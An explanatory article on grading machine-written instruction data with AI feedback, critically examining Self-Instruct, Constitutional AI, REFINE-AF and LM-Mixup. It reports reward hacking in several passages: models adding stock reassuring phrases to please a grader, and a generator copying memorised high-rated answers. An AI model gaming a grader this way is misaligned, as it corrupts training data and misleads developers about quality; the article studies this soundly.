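# AI Feedback for Synthetic Training Data: What Automated Graders Can and Cannot Measure

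## What does it mean to grade synthetic training data with AI feedback?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and another model, or a later version of the same one, learns from. AI feedback means that a model, instead of a person, judges text. Developers combine the two when they let an automated grader decide which machine-written text is good enough to train on.

Much of this data is used for instruction tuning. After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on many requests with suitable answers, after which it tends to follow requests. Each training example consists of an instruction, an optional input and an output. In an example from *SELF-INSTRUCT* by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), the instruction is to give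 the length of a word and the number of its vowels, the input is the word "hello", and the output is "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the output given the instruction and input. The model trained on the example is called the student, and the model that wrote it is called the generator.

People wrote the early instruction datasets, and the work was expensive. Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator needs imagination to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that most people propose tasks already popular in language research. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on making synthetic data more cheaply, gives privacy constraints as another reason good human data is scarce.

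### Self-Instruct and its errors

Wang and colleagues showed that a model could write most of an instruction dataset itself. They wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked case. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, did the rest in its plain pretrained form. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two machine-written, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
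2. GPT-3 sorts the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and all others.
3. GPT-3 writes inputs and outputs. Normally the input comes first. For classification tasks the label comes first and GPT-3 then writes an input to fit it, because the natural order gave lopsided data: for a task on detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 wrote mostly grammatical sentences.
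4. Filters thin out the result. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing instruction is below 0.7. (ROUGE-L measures how much of their word sequence two texts share, from 0 to 1.) Other filters drop instructions that mention images or graphs, exact duplicates, and cases that give one input two different outputs.

Repeating this many times produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 complete examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost $338 and raised its score on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark with 119 test tasks, from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

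None of the filters tests whether an answer is correct. To estimate how many answers were, one of the paper's authors checked one case for each of 200 randomly chosen instructions.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Is the instruction a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three parts valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 had responded to the instruction "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code. The percentages are rough because they come from one rater with a stake in the project, and sampling error alone is about seven points either way for the last figure. That is too little to explain the gap between 92% and 58%, so GPT-3 was far better at inventing tasks than at doing them.

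Self-Instruct argued that most of the faulty examples were still useful because they had the right format or were partly correct, and GPT-3's jump on the benchmark supports this. But the errors still made the student's answers worse. When the team later had a stronger model rewrite every output, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged, human raters gave their top rating to 54.4% of the student's answers, up from 44.4%. The 2022 paper had already suggested improving the data with human annotators or with a reward model trained to pick out the better generations.

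### Reward models, judges and rubrics

A grader is any automated system that scores text. Most graders are language models, but some are formulas that combine simple measurements of a text, as in REFINE-AF, a descendant of Self-Instruct.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of words. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred. The usual recipe, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a 2026 print edition, derives it, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that A wins is

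P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer wins, which is about 0.13 if that answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

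The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Because both answers in a pair belong to one prompt, adding ten to the scores of all answers on cooking and nothing to those on geometry would not increase the model's loss either. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another, even though the scores appear to share a scale.

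An LLM judge is a language model prompted with grading instructions and sometimes fine-tuned for grading. It can give each answer a single score. For example, *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns pretraining documents into instruction data on a very large scale, uses a small judge (3.8 billion parameters) to score answers from 1 (off topic) to 5 (answers the query with nothing vague or superfluous).

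A judge can also compare two answers. The prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, has the judge explain its comparison and then output A, B or a tie. It also includes instructions not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names, which suggests that judges are prone to these biases.

A judge with a rubric checks a response against a written list of weighted criteria, one by one. Lambert quotes a rubric for a prompt that requests five mysterious objects for a museum exhibition. Half of its ten items are hard rules, such as exactly five objects and a different culture and period for each, and the rest are looser principles, such as engaging language. Some rubrics use numerical weights, with negative ones for common mistakes. Language models often write the rubrics too, with a separate one for each prompt.

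Some tasks need no such judgement, because a program can run unit tests on code or compare the result of a calculation with the known solution. These checks give a clear pass or fail, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that they depend on problems with accessible answers. A generator that makes up its own tasks supplies no answer key. For example, nobody had written down the correct responses to GPT-3's 52,445 instructions. A grader for such data is usually reference-free, meaning it is given the instruction and the output but no known correct answer.

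A middle course is possible for data generated from a document. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) splits a response into individual claims and checks each against the source text, which can catch invented facts but not errors in the source.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A model therefore already does the scoring in the final stage. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons too.

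The term "AI feedback" comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to build an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels of harm. To guide the training on harm, people instead wrote a short list of principles, the constitution.

In the first stage, an assistant answered a provocative prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer several times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received the conversation, one of 16 principles and both answers, and the team recorded the probability it assigned to each answer being the better one, so the data reflected how close each comparison was. This procedure produced 182,831 comparisons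 for harmlessness. The team kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the founding case of RLAIF combined AI and human feedback. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained with human feedback. But when training went on too long, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. This was an early case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the grader instead of doing the task better.

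Cost explains much of what followed. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but much bias. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but collecting more data doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias, such as a preference for confident prose.

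### How scores change a model

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used, without any change to the model. Rejection sampling also generates and scores answers, but then fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each. The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt, or the five best answers overall. With the second method, the third prompt contributes two answers and the fifth contributes none, because its best score is only 0.6. This method relies on scores being comparable across prompts, which training the grader on pairs of answers does not guarantee.

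Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. It needs no separate reward model during training and no reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly has the model write new answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. An answer counts as good only if its reward exceeds that estimate. Liu and colleagues note that PPO requires running four models at once: the model being trained, the value model, the reference model and the reward model.

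Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives roughly +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. The first and third answers become more likely and the other two less likely. A poor answer still becomes more likely if the others in its group are worse.

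Both methods usually include a KL penalty. The full objective is then

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its own outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and the developer sets β to control how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text just because the grader scores it highly. It applies to good and bad changes alike, so it also limits real improvement.

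### Where the grader enters

In the simplest arrangement, the grader filters finished examples. *FineInstructions* keeps those that its judge scores 4 or 5 and discards the rest. Common software toolkits for synthetic data also combine generation, scoring and filtering, and according to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, they typically discard rejected examples permanently. Filtering does not change the generator. It requires a score threshold that means roughly the same thing for every example.

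A grader can also rank several candidate outputs for one instruction, so that a high-scoring and a low-scoring candidate form a preference pair for DPO. For this, the grader only has to order the candidates correctly. Liu and colleagues describe many variants. In one, a language model scores its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs over repeated rounds. In another, CoT-Self-Instruct, a reward model scores several answers to each new instruction, and the lowest score becomes the instruction's grade.

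Finally, the grader can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to write whatever scores well. The grader's errors matter much more here than in filtering. Suppose the grader slightly overrates long answers. If it is used as a filter, the answers it keeps are somewhat longer on average than the original pool, but the generator would have written them anyway. If it supplies the reward, long answers become more likely with each update, until the generator writes answers longer than any in the original pool, and nobody has tested the grader on answers that long.

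All this is now ordinary practice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls synthetic data "particularly well-established" in post-training, the phase after pretraining that includes instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues say reward models are commonly used to filter it automatically. Lambert goes further, writing that leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance, and he includes AI preference labels and output filtering among its regular uses. None of the three gives a percentage for how common these practices are, but the size of the datasets suggests why automated grading is widespread. Alpaca, an instruction dataset from 2023, has about 10 million training tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has about 10 billion, more than any team of annotators will read. Lambert also reports, however, that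 the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Three meanings of quality

When developers say that a grader improves the quality of synthetic data, they may mean that each output is more correct, relevant and clear as a response to its instruction. GPT-3's Python code about a salary fails by this standard. Most graders score only this kind of quality, one text at a time.

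A dataset's quality also depends on how its examples relate to one another. Fifty thousand flawless variations on counting the vowels in "hello" would each get the top grade, but a student model would learn only one skill from them. Self-Instruct addresses the relationship between examples by filtering out instructions that overlap too much with others and by writing class labels before inputs.

Data can also be judged by its training value, which is how much an example or a dataset improves a student on tasks it has not seen. Training value need not follow the grades. Barely half of the Self-Instruct examples in the check were valid throughout, but training on them still improved GPT-3 greatly. Conversely, Liu and colleagues cite work on reasoning data in which solutions polished by a stronger model received higher reward-model scores but could be less useful to small students than solutions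 closer to the student's own style.

A developer can test for training value directly, but this requires a second training run. The exercises in Lambert's textbook compare each student model trained on the grader's selection with one trained on a random selection from the same pool. If the grader's selection doesn't produce a better student, either the grader failed to separate good answers from bad or the pool had too few good ones.

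## How is a model trained against a grader to write training examples, and did it help?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is usually used to train an assistant. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) used it to train a generator, the model that writes training examples. They wanted to know whether small open models could do the work that Self-Instruct had given to GPT-3, and whether rewarding the generator for high automatic scores would lead to better students. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all date from 2023 and were already old when the paper appeared in May 2025.

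### The REFINE-AF pipeline

Stage 1 builds a pool of instructions almost as Self-Instruct does, with the same seed tasks, the same mix of eight instructions in each prompt and the same limit on ROUGE-L overlap. The main change is a longer prompt, taken from the Alpaca project, which asks for varied verbs and task types. This stage uses no reinforcement learning, so the grader does not influence which tasks the dataset contains.

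Stage 2 trains the model to turn an instruction into a complete example. The prompt contains a fixed set of worked tasks, such as sorting a list or converting 85°F to Celsius, followed by one instruction from the pool. The model writes an input and an output, and PPO updates the model using a weighted sum of four automatic scores for what it wrote. One score comes from a small reward model, and the other three are ratings of naturalness, coherence and understandability. The weights are adapted from an earlier study of instruction data.

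If x is the prompt with its instruction and y is everything the model writes in reply, training maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π_RL(y | x) / π_0(y | x) )

Here r is the grader's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to y, and π_0(y | x) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The logarithm is zero if the two probabilities are equal. If training has made y ten times more probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and a β of 0.1 would reduce the example's reward by 0.23 points. The KL penalty is β times this logarithm, averaged over the model's own outputs. Roy and colleagues specify only that β is positive, so readers can't tell how strongly the penalty kept the generator close to the starting model.

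Training ran for only 200 steps, with a batch size of 4 and 4 gradient accumulation steps, meaning that the program added up the gradients from four batches before each update to the model. The grader therefore scored at most 200 × 4 × 4 = 3,200 examples. The team used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, and loaded the model with four bits per weight to save memory.

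In stage 3, the trained generator takes the instructions in the pool one at a time and writes examples for them. From 15,000 instructions, Llama 2 7B produced 14,998 examples, Llama 2 13B 17,524 and Mistral 14,953. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model, the student, on these examples for three epochs (passes through the data). The student has had no reinforcement learning itself, so any benefit from the generator's training can come only through the text of the examples.

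On a single A100 graphics processor, generating the 15,000 instructions took about 20 days, while none of the later stages, including reinforcement learning, took more than 120 hours.

### Results against Self-Instruct

The generators learned to score higher. Roy and colleagues report a rank correlation between reward and training step of 0.55 for Llama 2 7B, 0.65 for Llama 2 13B and 0.56 for Mistral. A value of 1 would mean that the reward rose at every step. But rank correlation does not measure the size of the rise. A reward that rose from 0.30 to 0.31 could have the same correlation as one that rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The team also plotted the reward as a moving average over 30 steps. If they calculated the correlation from that smoothed curve, the smoothing would have made it higher.

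To check whether the data had improved, the team also ran Self-Instruct with the same three models and trained students on its examples. They tested all the students on the 119 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the benchmark used in the Self-Instruct paper, with 100 cases per task. The scores are average ROUGE-L, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Instructions | Self-Instruct | REFINE-AF | Difference | Tasks on which REFINE-AF scored higher |
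|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 5.80 | 5.96 | +0.16 | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 5.98 | 6.04 | +0.06 | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15,000 | 6.04 | 6.16 | +0.12 | 64.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.53 | 6.45 | −0.09 | 44.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 10,000 | 6.53 | 6.54 | +0.01 | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15,000 | 6.44 | 6.61 | +0.17 | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5,000 | 5.76 | 5.86 | +0.10 | 64.3% |
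| Mistral 7B | 10,000 | 5.85 | 5.97 | +0.13 | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 15,000 | 6.00 | 6.13 | +0.14 | 63.5% |

REFINE-AF is ahead in eight of the nine comparisons, by less than a tenth of a point on average. The paper's abstract describes "substantial improvements" in 63–66% of the tasks, but that percentage counts any gain, however small, and covers only the largest datasets. With 5,000 instructions, the 13B student did worse than its Self-Instruct counterpart on most tasks.

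The largest gain over the baseline, 0.17 points for the 13B model, is due in large part to a drop in the baseline's score. Between 10,000 and 15,000 instructions, the REFINE-AF student gained 0.08 points and the Self-Instruct baseline lost 0.08. More data of the same kind is unlikely to make a student worse, so the drop may reflect chance variation in the scores.

The share of tasks improved is stronger evidence than the averages. For the 13B model, 66.4% is 79 of the 119 tasks. If the two students were equally good and the tasks were independent, REFINE-AF would win about 60, give or take 11. But the tasks belong to only 12 categories, and students tend to do similarly on related tasks. Two students trained on different random samples of the same data could also differ slightly in style, such as how much they write, which could shift the results of many tasks in the same direction. The figures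 for the smaller models are also puzzling. For Llama 2 7B, 64.39% of 119 would be 76.6 tasks. All three of that model's percentages would fit a total of 132 tasks, which the paper does not explain.

REFINE-AF did better in 10 of 12 categories with Llama 2 7B, and in 8 of 12 with each of the other two models. With all three, it did slightly worse on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another.

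The best evidence for the method comes from human ratings. Roy and colleagues had the student models they trained answer 252 instructions that the Self-Instruct team had written for practical uses such as email and programming. They then rated the answers from A (valid and satisfactory) to D (irrelevant or invalid), without knowing which method had produced which answer. The REFINE-AF students got more A ratings and fewer D ratings. In one task, which was to complete a household budget by multiplying quantities by prices, the REFINE-AF student filled in all three subtotals correctly, while the Self-Instruct student gave 3,000 instead of 600 for four apples at 150 each. The blinding makes these ratings fairly credible, although the raters had designed the method and the paper presents the overall results only as a chart.

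### What a ROUGE-L score of 6 means

ROUGE-L compares a student's answer with a reference answer written in advance. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced this family of measures for comparing computer-written summaries with ideal summaries by people. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer m words and the reference n words, the usual form of the score is

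100 × 2L / (m + n)

If the reference is "The meeting is on Tuesday", the wrong answer "The meeting is on Thursday" scores 80 on ROUGE-L because it shares four of its five words with the reference, while the correct answer "Tuesday" scores 33. Errors like these partly even out over thousands of answers. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) reports that earlier work on this benchmark found human ratings align quite well with ROUGE-L across a variety of tasks. That supports using ROUGE-L to tell a good model from a bad one, but not necessarily to interpret a difference of 0.12 points.

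All the students in the REFINE-AF experiments scored between 5.7 and 6.7, which is very low. In the Self-Instruct paper, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before instruction tuning and 39.9 after it. GPT-3 is much larger than Llama 2, but size doesn't explain the low scores, because T5-LM, which has 11 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, scored 25.7 in the same paper. According to *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023), even a program that copies the input as its answer scores 14.2 on the benchmark's test tasks, more than twice what any REFINE-AF student scored.

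Yet the same students could complete a budget table, so they were more capable than their scores suggest. They may have given an answer and then kept writing. Wang and colleagues observed that untuned GPT-3 produces irrelevant and repetitive text and "does not know when to stop generation". If the reference is one word and a student writes that word followed by 99 others, the score is 100 × 2 / 101, or about 2. The students scored between 1.6 and 2.1 on textual entailment, where answers are normally short labels. They did best on grammar correction, scoring 30 to 37, where extra text lowers the score less because the reference repeats most of the input. These scores fit the explanation, but Roy and colleagues do not discuss why the scores are so low, and a fault in the test set-up could also be the cause.

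If the students did run on, their scores depended heavily on length. When an answer is much longer than the reference, the score is roughly proportional to 1/m, so cutting 2% of the surplus text raises it by about 2%. Llama 2 7B's score rose by 2%, from 6.04 to 6.16. A student that learned from its training examples to stop slightly earlier could produce that whole gain without getting more answers right. The paper does not report how long the students' answers were.

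### Did the examples become more correct?

The benchmark tests the generator only indirectly, through a student model trained on its examples. Roy and colleagues also had a reviewer check 100 examples from each trained generator, using the same questions used to check GPT-3's data.

| Question | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3 (Self-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction a valid task? | 90% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
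| Does the input suit the instruction? | 81% | 83% | 76% | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% | 65% | 64% | 58% |

With 100 examples, the sampling error on each correctness figure is nearly ten points either way, so none is clearly different from GPT-3's 58%. Different people also did the checking. Matching the data of a 175-billion-parameter model is still an achievement for a model with 7 billion. But the paper gives no correctness figures for the same models before stage 2, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning against the grader made the outputs more correct. More than a third of the outputs were still wrong after training.

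### The missing comparisons

Roy and colleagues compare REFINE-AF only with Self-Instruct. They do not report a comparison with the obvious alternative to reinforcement learning, rejection sampling from the untrained generator with the same formula as grader. If a student trained on the selected examples did just as well, there would be no reason to run PPO.

Filtering a generator's output can be a strong alternative to training the generator against a grader. In *RewardDS*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a student model for specialised work without giving it private records. They fine-tuned a small generator on the private data but never trained it on a grader's score. Instead, a reward model kept the highest-scoring examples, and the student rewrote answers between rounds of training, using feedback on good and bad candidates. On programming problems, where a program can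 check the answers, the student solved 32.4% at the first attempt, compared with 23.0% without the filter and 18.8% before any fine-tuning. With ten attempts per problem, training on synthetic data without the filter lowered the share solved from 42.1% to 35.0%.

The paper also reports no repeated runs. It includes significance tests for individual task categories, but gives only one score for each combination of model, method and dataset size. Training again with only the random seed changed would show how much the score varies by chance, which matters a great deal when the gains are this small.

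The two pipelines may also have differed in more than the reinforcement learning. They used the same prompt template to write instructions, but the paper does not state that they used the same instructions. For classification tasks, the original Self-Instruct wrote the label before the input, a step missing from REFINE-AF's description. If the baseline kept that step, it could explain some of the difference between the students.

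Using a larger model helped more than training against the grader. At 15,000 instructions, moving from Llama 2 7B to 13B raised the REFINE-AF score by 0.45 points, about three times the gain from reinforcement learning. Both the generator and the student were larger, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. But *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* found that student quality depended mainly on the generator's size, and less on filtering and repairing rejected examples.

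### LM-Mixup, a later generator trained on a judge's ratings

*LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator with a more elaborate reward and tested its data more thoroughly. The generator merges several poor examples on one topic into a single better one. To create its training data, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote examples from Wikipedia passages and rated them, and the team kept those rated at least 4 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini then wrote between 2 and 20 worse versions of each. The resulting dataset has about 145,000 items, each pairing a set of poor examples with the good one they were made from.

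The generator, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, first learned by ordinary fine-tuning to produce the good example from the poor ones. GRPO then trained it on a reward with three parts:

- Quality counts for half. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rate every output during training would be slow, so the program finds the most similar texts among about 100,000 that GPT-4o-mini has already rated, and estimates a rating from theirs. An estimate of 4 or more earns the full reward and one between 3 and 4 earns 0.3. On average the estimate is off by 0.33 to 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 5.
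- Alignment counts for 40%. The output must be close enough in meaning to the known good example. This grader is therefore not reference-free, unlike the one in REFINE-AF.
- Format counts for 10%.

GPT-4o-mini rated outputs on unseen test items at an average of 2.86 for the original Qwen model, 3.28 after fine-tuning alone, and 3.66 after reinforcement learning. Its own attempts at the task averaged 3.37. Reinforcement learning therefore raised this judge's ratings beyond what fine-tuning achieved, but the reward was built to predict those same ratings, so 3.66 is close to a score on the training objective rather than an independent measure of quality. The gain was also uneven. Between the original model and the final one, the average rating rose from 3.33 to 4.17 on question-and-answer pairs but fell slightly on paragraphs, from 3.34 to 3.31.

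Deng and colleagues also trained students and averaged their scores over five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering. None of these scores is a rating by GPT-4o-mini. The data came from 300,000 examples drawn from public instruction datasets. GPT-4o-mini had rated about 30,000 of them at 4 or above, and the generator merged examples from the remaining 270,000. Every student in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 examples unless the table gives another number.

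| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half high-rated originals, half merged by LM-Mixup | 61.5 |
| Selected by DS2 | 61.4 |
| Half high-rated originals, half low-rated originals | 57.9 |
| Whole pool (300,000) | 57.7 |
| Random selection | 57.4 |
| No fine-tuning | 46.6 |
| Half high-rated originals, half merged by the untrained generator | 45.4 |

DS2 is a filter that corrects the same judge's ratings for noise, then selects examples that are both highly rated and unusual. It scored within 0.1 points of the trained generator. Results were also close with other student models. LM-Mixup's best mixture scored 51.8 against 52.0 for DS2 on Mistral 7B, and 36.8 against 36.6 on Llama 2 7B. The DS2 figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. Training a generator on the judge's ratings was no better here than filtering with them. REFINE-AF lacks this kind of comparison.

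LM-Mixup made low-rated examples useful by merging them. Replacing the raw examples with merged ones raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.5, which could matter in a field with few good examples.

The team did not train a student on data from the generator that had only been fine-tuned, so how much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning is unknown. The untrained generator is a poor substitute, because ordinary fine-tuning might have closed much of its 16-point gap to LM-Mixup. The untrained generator's data left the student worse off than no fine-tuning at all, and about half of the gap comes from the multilingual benchmark, where the student scored 22.9 instead of 64.6.

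Deng and colleagues tested what each part of the reward contributes by removing it. Without the quality part, the generator behaved much like the version with fine-tuning alone. Without the alignment part, it began reproducing memorised answers from the rated texts, whatever the input was. They call this reward hacking, since copying earns a high score when the score depends on resemblance to highly rated texts. The alignment part kept the generator on topic by comparing its output with known good examples, which are not available for a generator that invents its own tasks.

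Some newer methods reward a generator for its effect on a student model rather than for the quality of its text. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) describes training a generator with GRPO, using each example's estimated effect on a target model as the reward. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a question generator's reward depends on how a fixed student and teacher respond to its questions.

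## What does a reward formula built from text-quality scores measure?

REFINE-AF's reward for an example is a weighted sum of four scores and a constant:

r = 0.0078 × Rew − 0.4421 × Und + 0.3212 × Nat + 0.1520 × Coh − 0.0274

Rew is the output of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Und, Nat and Coh are scores from 0 to 1 for understandability, naturalness and coherence, and all three come from UniEval, an automatic grader from 2022. The constant doesn't affect which text scores higher, but the minus sign before Und gives a text a higher reward for being less understandable.

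### How UniEval scores a text

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, trained UniEval from T5-large, a language model made by Google, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Each quality has its own question, and the score is

P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The team had few human ratings to train on, so they used good existing texts as positive examples and applied rules to damage those texts and create negative examples. To make an incoherent summary, for example, a program replaced one sentence with a sentence from a different summary.

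They then compared the scores with human ratings of replies in conversations. The correlation was 0.595 for coherence and 0.444 for naturalness. UniEval had not been trained on understandability, so they used that quality to show that it could handle a new one. They asked it "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" and got a correlation of 0.380. That was higher than the best earlier metric's 0.326, but it means that the score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the human ratings. The understandability score has the largest coefficient in REFINE-AF's formula.

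### Where the coefficients come from

Roy and colleagues took the numbers from *Instruction Mining* (Cao, Kang and Sun, 2023). Cao and colleagues wanted to predict how good a dataset would be for instruction tuning without training a model on it. They built 129 datasets of 1,000 examples each by mixing data from Alpaca, OpenAssistant, Stack Exchange and wikiHow in random proportions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset and measured each fine-tuned model's loss on answers GPT-4 had written to 80 prompts. A lower loss means the model assigns a higher probability to GPT-4's words. The losses ranged from 0.958 to 1.048, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 38% and 35% per token.

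A linear regression then related the logarithm of the loss to the average scores of each dataset:

log(loss) ≈ 0.0274 − 0.0078 × Rew + 0.4421 × Und − 0.3212 × Nat − 0.1520 × Coh

REFINE-AF uses the same numbers with the signs reversed. Its reward is therefore a forecast of how well Llama 2 7B would predict GPT-4's answers after training on 1,000 examples with these average scores.

The regression explains about half of the variation in log loss (R² = 0.522). The coefficient for coherence is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The coefficients for naturalness and understandability are significant, but Cao and colleagues chose the four scores from a longer list partly by their p-values, which makes the coefficients look more significant than they are.

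To explain the sign for understandability, Cao and colleagues suggest that the score represents sentence complexity, and Roy and colleagues repeat this reading. But the score is the probability of "Yes" to a question about whether the text is understandable, so a high value should mean low complexity. Cao and colleagues also suggest in *Instruction Mining* that UniEval, which was built for English, may misjudge translation tasks.

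### A worked example

One of the 129 datasets has the following average scores.

| Term | Average score | Coefficient in r | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rew | 0.248 | +0.0078 | +0.0019 |
| Und | 0.778 | −0.4421 | −0.3440 |
| Nat | 0.718 | +0.3212 | +0.2306 |
| Coh | 0.904 | +0.1520 | +0.1374 |
| Constant | | | −0.0274 |
| r | | | −0.0014 |

The forecast loss is e^0.0014, or 1.001, and the measured loss was 0.996. As a prediction, this is good.

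If a generator lowered understandability by 0.10 and changed nothing else, the reward would rise by 0.044, about half the difference in log loss between the best and worst of the 129 datasets. To get the same gain from the reward model's score, Rew, the generator would have to raise it by about 5.7 points, but the dataset averages ranged only from 0.11 to 3.27. The formula therefore rewards less understandable text and gives very little weight to its one component trained on human preferences.

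Rew has a small coefficient in the rule, but it can still decide which examples a filter keeps, because scores for single examples can differ by much more than dataset averages do. When Cao and colleagues left out one score at a time, refitted the rule and used it to select data, leaving out Rew hurt the results most overall.

Lowering understandability alone would also be hard for a generator, because UniEval's naturalness score tends to fall with it. If both scores fall by 0.10, the text is worse but the reward still rises slightly, by 0.012.

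In an unrelated experiment, *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) reports UniEval scores for the replies of Pythia, a family of open language models, before and after fine-tuning on conversations. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, understandability rose from 0.35 to 0.76, naturalness from 0.35 to 0.73 and coherence from 0.79 to 0.95. Yet with these scores, the sum of the three UniEval terms in REFINE-AF's formula falls from 0.078 to 0.041. Rew would have to be 4.7 points higher after fine-tuning for the better replies to earn the higher reward. The same reversal occurs with the 410-million-parameter model, but not with the smallest model, because its coherence rose so much, from 0.53 to 0.90.

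### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A formula could predict a house's heating bill from the readings of two thermometers side by side outside. Because the readings are nearly equal, coefficients of −1 and −1 would predict almost the same bills as −5 and +3. But anyone who took the second formula as advice would try to lower the bill by cooling the second thermometer with ice.

Naturalness and understandability rise and fall together across the 129 datasets, so the signs of their coefficients depend on the details of the fit. The first version of *Instruction Mining* used 78 datasets of 2,000 examples each, the original LLaMA 7B and answers from GPT-3.5. When Cao and colleagues included all their candidate scores in that regression, higher understandability predicted a lower loss and higher naturalness a higher one, the reverse of the later result. Both estimates had standard errors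 larger than the coefficients. The final rule in that version dropped all three UniEval scores and kept Rew, with a coefficient nearly twenty times as large as the one REFINE-AF inherited.

The way the datasets were mixed makes this problem worse. With four sources, three of the proportions determine the fourth. Apart from sampling noise, the proportions also determine the average of every score. The four averages therefore depend on only three free numbers and cannot all vary independently, so the data do little to separate the effects of the four scores.

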